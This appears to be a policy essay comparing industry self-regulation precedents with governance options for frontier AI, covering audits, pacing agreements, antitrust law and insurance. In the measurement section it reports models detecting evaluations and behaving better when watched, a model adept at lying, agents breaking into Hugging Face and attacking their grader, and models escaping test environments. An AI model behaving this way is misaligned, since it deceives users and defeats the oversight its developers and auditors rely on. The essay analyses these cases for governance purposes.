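In three of these histories, the first disaster led to a voluntary programme and a later one led to binding rules. This happened in grid reliability after the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, in chemical process safety after Bhopal and the American explosions of 1989 and 1990, and in winter preparation after the Texas freezes of 2011 and 2021.

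A second disaster probably matters more than the first because it discredits the claim that the industry can manage the problem alone. By then there are also written standards to enforce. After the 2003 blackout, for example, investigators could point to voluntary standards that FirstEnergy had violated, so the obvious remedy was to make them mandatory.

Disasters mostly sped up or widened proposals that officials and experts had already made. ISO/IEC 27001 is the clearest exception, since it spread around the world without any single disaster behind it. The nuclear training rule is also an exception, because it came from a statute and a lawsuit rather than a second accident.

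### A common fate

Reicin's *Industry Self-Regulation* cites research by Michael Cusumano, Annabelle Gawer and David Yoffie that found self-regulation works best among a small number of similar, interdependent firms with shared challenges. Reicin runs an organisation that administers self-regulation programmes, so he has a stake in the subject, but INPO's history supports the finding. The roughly fifty chief executives involved could fit in one room, and an accident at one company could harm the others.

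Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, defend the idea that such groups can control their members. They argue that economists have largely ignored effective self-regulation because they study individual behaviour, and that regulatory theorists dismissed it too early. Gunningham and Rees examine it from five angles:

- institutions that mediate between firms and the state;
- industrial morality;
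- ways of making responsibility part of an institution;
- responses to outside pressure;
- the roles of the state and third parties.

The last two angles matter for INPO, where shared professional norms had the most effect when the NRC could also close a plant.

FINRA fits this condition worst. It regulates thousands of competing firms, far too many for pressure among chief executives to work. A worse problem is that its predecessor, NASD, did contain a smaller group with a strong common interest, the Nasdaq market makers, and they kept spreads wide at investors' expense. A common fate helps the public only if the firms lose when the public loses. Nuclear operators were in that position, but the market makers gained from their customers' losses.

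### The power to punish

Without sanctions, a code can attract firms with poor records, which have the most to gain from a respectable label. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls this adverse selection and bases the argument mainly on studies of Responsible Care, including one with Jennifer Nash that compared four trade-association programmes. The label can also serve as evidence of due diligence in court. Once these firms have joined, they may take less care because the label protects them, which is a case of moral hazard.

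A hypothetical example shows how sanctions change which firms join an industry association. Suppose membership is worth $1 million a year to a dirty firm, which would have to spend $3 million a year to follow the association's code. Membership is worth $300,000 a year to a clean firm, which already does most of what the code requires and could comply for $100,000. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the code and gains $1 million, while the clean firm joins, complies and gains $200,000. If the association reliably expels violators, the dirty firm stays out because joining and complying would lose it $2 million a year, and the clean firm still gains $200,000.

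Trade associations find it hard to expel members because they rely on members' support. Nash notes that an association that acts as its industry's environmental regulator risks alienating its members, who can get many of the benefits of its lobbying without belonging. Informal groups can punish more harshly, and Lenox gives the example of New England lobster fishermen who cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfish. But companies cannot legally destroy a competitor's property, and a firm can escape an association's penalties by leaving. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes voluntary rules as producing "a floor that binds only the signatories".

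If the condition for success is the power to exclude violators, NERC fits it worst. Disconnecting a badly run utility would punish its customers, so NERC relies on fines. A better condition is the power to impose a serious penalty that a firm cannot avoid by quitting. Visa, NIH, FINRA and NERC all have that power, but the chemical association did not.

Codification tended to be faster when an organization could attach a code to a power it already had. Visa's rules already governed the banks that handled card payments, NIH already awarded grants, and the offshore regulator already controlled the right to drill. Codification took much longer where Congress had to create the power. NERC's standards stayed voluntary for about 39 years, and 50 years passed between brokers' first code and nearly universal compulsory membership. Existing power did not guarantee speed, however, since the offshore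 regulator left RP 75 voluntary for 17 years.

### A regulator in the background

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when promises to self-regulate lead to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

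The finding about threats seems to contradict Cusumano and his co-authors, who conclude that self-regulation may work best when combined with credible threats of government regulation. But an industry that fears a new law has a reason to make its voluntary programme work, while a single plant that signs up because it is about to be fined may do just enough to satisfy the inspector.

The result for poor compliers suggests that a voluntary code may not reform the worst firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Every facility in their sample was already subject to a binding federal law, so their results may not apply to an industry without a regulator.

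PCI DSS fits this condition least well, because the card companies had enough private power to make it compulsory for merchants across the country without a public regulator.

### RAND's four elements

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, electricity, health care and payment cards. They identify four elements that a regime needs if firms are to comply:

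1. leadership and institutional capacity, meaning the authority, expertise and staff to run the regime;
2. security requirements that define what firms must do;
3. compliance verification, such as audits and reporting;
4. enforcement, through penalties, loss of benefits or public disclosure.

The study finds that regimes achieve less compliance when any of these is weak. The federal health-privacy rules, for example, cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The study also recommends matching requirements to each firm's risk and capacity, and consulting the people the rules affect.

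Lists like this one leave out disasters and common fate because they explain how a regime works once it exists, not how it came to exist. The researchers also say that they could not firmly conclude which approach gives the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are. Their evidence is therefore mostly about compliance, and a firm can comply with a weak rule without becoming much safer.

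### Outside checks

The best evidence for outside checks comes from inspections that replaced self-reporting. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented required controls, including multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts, according to Mitch and colleagues. Federal auditors found similar gaps at health organisations when they began checking them proactively.

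These audits show that self-reports are unreliable, but they don't measure how much security improves when auditors take over. Responsible Care fits the condition worst here, because its apparent reduction in accidents came before it had outside auditors, and two studies found no effect after certification became compulsory. PCI DSS also gives reason for caution, since most merchants that pay for professional assessments have been out of full compliance a few months later. The quality of the check matters too, as Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanning tools used to certify merchants failed to detect known vulnerabilities.

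Outside audits seem to help most when the auditor has little reason to please the client and the standard requires measures that would reduce the risk. Responsible Care's pollution code required little that would do so.

### Concrete requirements

Auditors need requirements that two people would interpret in the same way. BSI met this need with a separate specification, and the card companies met it with detailed technical controls. Mitch and colleagues explain that detailed rules suit payment cards because merchants, processors and banks all handle similar data. Chemical sites vary much more. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make sense for an isolated plant but not for a university laboratory on an open campus, where controlling access to one building would be more effective.

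Flexible rules make more work for the regulator, which has to judge whether each firm's plan is good enough. They also take expertise that small firms may lack. Some small health care providers, for example, struggled to complete federally required risk assessments.

INPO fits this condition worst. Its reviewers judge plants against a standard of excellence and rely heavily on their own experience. They can be strict because, unlike card-security assessors, they do not compete for clients.

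A vaguely worded text can still become law. The offshore regulator made RP 75 compulsory even though API had written it as advice, and FERC approved 56 standards while ordering significant improvements to them. Both agencies then had to fix or work around the weaknesses, so concrete wording matters more to how useful a binding rule is than to whether it becomes binding.

### Who holds the pen

A review of evidence on self-regulation, published by the UK government, found that involving regulated firms in its design can add expertise and encourage participation, but giving them too much influence may lower standards. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon reached a similar view of the American Petroleum Institute (API). Mitch and colleagues cite a federal finding that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully address best practice.

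If success means becoming binding, RP 75 fits this condition worst, because the regulator adopted in full a text written by the industry's main lobby. The Chemical Safety Board's criticisms of RP 75 support the condition if success means safety.

The card companies were not independent either, but they wrote fairly strict rules because merchants would bear most of the cost. The incentives of whoever writes a standard depend on who pays for compliance as well as on who employs the writer. Public agencies have weaknesses too. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, according to a review that Mitch and colleagues cite.

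### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Industry groups have also played a large part in aviation safety, though aviation is not among the seven precedents. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) compare aviation with nuclear power, using evidence that includes regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They take four lessons from voluntary safety measures in each industry and use these lessons to support five recommendations for AI industry consortia and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by drawing on companies' expertise and resources.

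In both aviation and nuclear power, a government agency licenses the operators and can ground an aircraft or close a reactor. These cases are therefore good evidence that a voluntary programme can add to strong regulation, which agrees with Short and Toffel's results, but much weaker evidence that a programme can replace such regulation.

### How much eight histories can show

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* also had trouble finding enough cases. It rated past efforts for their similarity to AI development, partly by intuition, and kept six after dropping one for lack of information. It says such efforts are rare because few powerful technologies have both civilian and harmful uses, and governments developed many of those.

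With so few cases, a condition can match the outcomes by luck. If five of eight codes became binding, a trait shared by five codes at random would have a 1 in 56 chance of matching exactly the binding ones. Testing seven independent traits of this kind would give about a 12 percent chance of at least one perfect match by luck. Near matches are much more likely, and judgement calls make them easier to find. Card fraud, for example, could count as a shared disaster or as an ordinary cost of business.

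The conditions also tend to occur together. INPO had a disaster, a small membership, visiting inspectors and a strong regulator, so nobody can tell how it would have done without one of them. The UK government's review describes the same problem for self-regulation generally, since most initiatives use all or most of the design features that researchers try to assess separately. The variety of industries also makes it hard to generalise.

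PCI DSS became compulsory without a public regulator, and ISO/IEC 27001 began as a company-backed text and became an international standard without a shared disaster. These cases show that neither a regulator nor a disaster is necessary for those outcomes, but a single case cannot show that any condition is sufficient.

Changes within one industry are better evidence of cause than comparisons between industries, because the companies and technology stay roughly the same. In offshore drilling, for example, making RP 75 mandatory clearly meant that more companies had to follow it, but it is much harder to tell whether this prevented any blowouts.

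## Where the analogy with frontier AI breaks down

Evidence from older industries is useful for AI only where AI resembles them in the ways that mattered. AI differs from them in at least seven of those ways. There is a counterargument to each difference, though some are weak.

### Measurement

An engineer can define a safe relief valve as one that opens at a stated pressure, and can check this on a test bench. Air in a BSL-3 laboratory must flow inward, which can be checked with a gauge. Neither the valve nor the laboratory works better when an inspector is present.

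Tests can miss abilities that an AI model has. The score depends on the prompts, tools and time that the testers provide, so a low score may only mean that they didn't find the right approach. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, testers who make 100 attempts have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A million users making one attempt each would see it about 1,000 times.

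Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Humans scored 0.92.

Later in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert behaviour in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the two organisations found that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

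Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how, in July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. INPO teams never had to evaluate a reactor that tried to interfere with the evaluation. Testing can still work, though. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after internal tests found it was adept at lying to users.

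The best reply is that much of AI safety is ordinary engineering. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An inspector could have tested that switch much as one tests a valve. Inspectors could also test the barriers meant to keep a model off the internet during a test, and the access controls on its weights. The scientists at Asilomar also wrote useful containment rules before they could measure the danger, but they started with strict ones.

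### What an auditor could check now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, such as training records, governance documents and staff interviews. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Covering internal models matters because OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage in July.

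The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more internal information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

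Suppose a developer says that it tests every model before internal use and that only 50 employees can access the weights. An auditor at AAL-1 could test a particular model but would have to trust the developer about much of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor could check the claims against access logs and test records, and interview the staff who ran the tests. If the company kept a second set of records, the auditor might still miss it.

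Auditors also need to know which promises to check. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An audit of the legal document alone could find no violations even if the company fell short of its more ambitious policy. Brundage and colleagues propose checking companies against their own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, which would partly solve this problem.

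They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and software. Each finding should state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if those assumptions stop being true. Annual card-security reports have no such feature.

To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body would probably fail, as Britain's c:cure scheme did, unless the law required its approval.

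Experience with voluntary access has been mixed. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the full employee-like access it promised, in order to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture could survive losing a client, but $200 million a year is still a strong incentive to please one. Anthropic also decided in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI Security Institute before release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model.

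### Pace

ISO and IEC give a committee up to 36 months to take a standard to the approval stage. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in 36 months. If models could do two-hour tasks when a committee first met, they could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by the deadline.

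This calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would give about 12 doublings and a factor of roughly 5,000. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 was about seven months, which would give five doublings and a factor of about 35. METR also said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that point. The tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can do tasks 512 times longer is not 512 times more dangerous.

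Even on the slowest of these estimates, a fixed capability threshold would end up badly out of date. But a standard does not need to contain one. ISO/IEC 27001 has lasted since 2005 partly because it specifies a process and leaves each firm to identify its own threats. An AI standard could fix the testing method and put the list of tests in an annex that a smaller group updates.

The length of the drafting cycle is largely a choice. Thomas would let his AI version of FINRA change its testing benchmarks with immediate effect, as FINRA does with minor rules. If the supervising agency had 60 days to suspend a change, as the SEC does, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about 40 percent in that time, assuming it doubles every four months.

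The other way to close the gap is to slow the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and he wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that includes speed limits on this process. The nearest precedent is the 1974 request that scientists hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments, but those scientists were mostly academics and were not giving up sales.

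### Who could shut out a violator

Visa could charge a merchant's bank, and the NRC could close a reactor. At least four groups might have similar power over an AI developer.

Chip and cloud suppliers have the most direct control, because nobody can train a frontier model without a huge amount of computing power. Cutting off supply would stop a developer from training models as well as selling them. But a chip maker that enforced a private safety code would be turning away its own customers. Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing, also develop models, so they would be punishing rivals, whereas Visa did not compete with the shops that had to follow its rules.

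Antitrust law may also get in the way of suppliers enforcing safety standards. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson worries less about the AI developers than about monopolies in chips, energy and construction that could squeeze them. A supplier that cut off a developer over safety would invite that complaint. The government can restrict access itself, as it did in June when it put two Anthropic models under export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a bipartisan push for tighter controls on chip exports, although its purpose is to keep chips from China, not to enforce safety rules at home.

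Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. This could help because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to buy a $10 billion safeguard that would remove the risk. An insurer that covered the whole loss would have to charge about $20 billion without the safeguard, so buying it would save the developer money.

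No insurer could cover a $2 trillion disaster. Private insurers sell nuclear plants policies of only $500 million each, according to Thomas, which is one four-thousandth of that amount. He also notes that cyber insurers failed for decades to reduce their customers' risk, and have recently succeeded mainly by getting them to adopt old practices such as installing software patches on time.

Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, agrees that ordinary insurance won't work. He proposes that the law require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which standard policies usually exclude. Ideally, they would jointly own one specialised insurer, and the law would bar them from relying on an insurer owned by a single developer. The joint insurer could set premiums, inspect its members and fund safety research. Trout expects none of this to happen without a mandate. The insurer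 would also need a cap on its payouts, so it would only partly correct developers' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that government buyers require audits as a condition of contracts, especially in health and defence, and that the contracts require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. These conditions would work as NIH grant conditions do, but only on companies that want the contracts enough to comply. A developer with large private sales could turn them down.

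The European Commission has the strongest formal power of the four. It can tell a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine it for refusing. Losing Europe would hurt any of the leading companies, though they could keep developing models and selling them elsewhere.

Market access and government contracts also apply only to models that a company wants to sell, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Only someone with power over training, or over the company as a whole, could have acted before the attack.

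### Common fate

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, so one company's accident delayed others. No regulator stopped work at Anthropic or Google after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some of its training, but a pause at one company gives its competitors a chance to get ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace.

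The companies also appear to see a shared problem. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call, and he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, which is close to what INPO does.

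Endorsements are easy to give, however. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's was three words long and that his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Zuckerberg did not endorse the call.

In a statement quoted in Lawfare, a leading developer said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Suppose two developers each value slowing down together at 3, racing together at 2, racing while the other slows at 4, and slowing alone at 1. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and inspection would not change that. Now suppose that a reckless developer's accident would hurt it badly enough to reduce the value of racing while the other slows from 4 to 2.5. Each developer would then prefer to slow down, provided it could see that the other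 was doing so.

If the statement is sincere, the companies are closer to the second case, and embedded evaluators could supply the missing evidence. But so far, competitive pressure has often outweighed caution. Thomas cites OpenAI's decision to spend less time testing models before release and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". He says that when Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This may well spread practices that job candidates can see and care about, such as publishing safety research, but it is less likely to spread expensive precautions that nobody outside the company notices. thezvi adds that a company has to stay near the front for this to work, which speeds up the race that Amodei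 wants to slow.

Regulation and shared liability created part of the utilities' common fate. AI developers share a weaker common fate based on reputation, which a law could strengthen through regulation and shared liability.

### Competition law

Unlike most of the utilities that founded INPO, AI developers compete with one another, and an agreement among competitors to slow down is hard to distinguish from an agreement to produce less.

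The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without asking about their effects, including those whose only purpose is to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks a pacing agreement could fall into the stricter category. It also notes that wording matters, since a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

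Good intentions are a poor defence against antitrust claims. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A few days later, FTC chair Ferguson, giving his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks the regulation would keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Aidan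 Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

The Nasdaq market makers, who kept spreads wide under a regulator they dominated, are good evidence for Ferguson's worry. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, Amodei answered an earlier version of the charge by saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue. SB 53 exempts such firms from its main duties, which protects them from the cost of the rules but not from an agreement among large firms about what to release and when.

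Several people who know the law well think ordinary safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the same of legitimate cooperation on safety and security. It also reports that Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a concern. In 2014 the department and the FTC said companies could share technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures, with little antitrust risk, and this guidance extends naturally to reports of dangerous model behaviour.

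That policy covered warnings, not agreements about the pace of development. The officials' reassurance therefore applies to the part of Amodei's plan that was already fairly safe. Agency guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though courts may find it persuasive.

It is hard to tell how much the law has held back safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only publicly released ones, and another Lawfare article suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. The binding agreement they were negotiating in 2026 to repeat the tests also covered only commercially available models. But a company has good reason to keep an unreleased model away from its main rival even if the law allows sharing it.

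Congress may settle part of the question. Republican senator Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The article cites a Bloomberg report that the measure had been added to the annual defence bill. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that developers who use an exemption should have to release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

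Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much bigger request: a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The precedents give little support for granting that without supervision, since even FINRA's members can agree on common rules only under the SEC's oversight.

A properly constituted standards body would already have some antitrust protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of its standards work, and if it notifies the government of that work, it faces only actual rather than triple damages. To qualify, it needs the same five attributes OMB expects of a consensus standards body, so a closed group of three developers would be excluded. The protection covers the body but not the companies on its committees.

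### Foreign developers and open models

American rules bind foreign developers only if they want something from the United States. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most of the leading American developers. According to Just Security, he testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that the lead had shrunk to between four and six. He partly blamed distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. A three-month pause that foreign developers ignored would use up between half and three-quarters of the remaining lead.

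The Forum's members want permission to cooperate against distillation, so they have a reason to stress the threat. Their explanation also weakens the case against slowing down. If foreign developers catch up partly by copying American models, they would have less to copy during an American pause, so the lead would shrink by less than the calculation suggests.

Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which runs peer reviews like INPO's. China and the United States also both have a vote in ISO. But the first Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper *Global Times* as calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's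 AI development. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step.

Open models are a harder problem because nobody can take them back. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and block dangerous requests. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without those checks and cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. A regulator can close a reactor or order a car recall, but it can't delete every copy of a file. The Manhattan Institute says that developers who want a model they can run and modify themselves increasingly start with Chinese ones.

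Open models would have to meet all of a standard's requirements before release. Testers would need to remove a model's safeguards and see what it could then do. A developer that accepts the standard would probably follow it, but one that doesn't could release its model worldwide within hours.

### Learning from disaster

Most of the precedents became binding only after people had died or millions had lost power. Thomas argues that this sequence is unacceptable for AI if the companies' own warnings are right, because some of the harm would be irreversible and no court could compensate the victims. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could be able to take over the entire internet. He offered this as a worry, without a measurement or a probability, but a company that sells the technology has little to gain from exaggerating the danger to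 its regulators unless it expects the resulting rules to help it.

Near misses, rather than disasters, might prompt action. AI developers have plenty of them. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. Six days after Amodei's essay, California's governor ordered a group of experts to recommend, within two months, stronger safety laws.

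The older industries also had near misses, and responded to them unevenly. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico changed little, but the 2013 attack on a California substation led to a mandatory security standard in about a year and a half. FERC already had the power to order such a standard. The offshore regulator had similar power over drilling but chose to wait for the industry to act.

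A near miss can be enough to bring about formal standards if a public authority has the power to respond and is willing to use it. In the United States, several bills would create such powers for AI, but none has become law. President Trump has called the safety warnings a "hoax". Near misses also help only if failures become more severe gradually. If small incidents are followed by catastrophic ones within a few model generations, there may be too little time between warnings to act on them.

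### What better design could change

A standard could avoid the delay in drafting by fixing its method and leaving the list of tests to a faster procedure. Assigning technical work to an open standards body, and anything that affects the pace of development to a public supervisor, could remove most of the obstacle from competition law. Congress could give an agency power over training as well as sales, and make developers share the cost of one another's accidents. Auditors could start now at the lower assurance levels, provided someone other than the client decided which auditors were qualified.

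Institutional design could reduce the measurement problem but not solve it, because no institution can prove through testing that a model lacks an ability. Until the science improves, a cautious standard would therefore have to require stronger safeguards than the test results alone justify. Companies would have a reason to resist this because it would cost them money.

Other differences would remain even under a very good American law. The law could not bind a developer abroad that needs neither American chips nor American customers, and it could not recall an open model after release. It also could not ensure that a small accident comes before a large one. A regulator could require companies to report every near miss, but it would still have to impose costly rules to prevent harm that had not yet happened.
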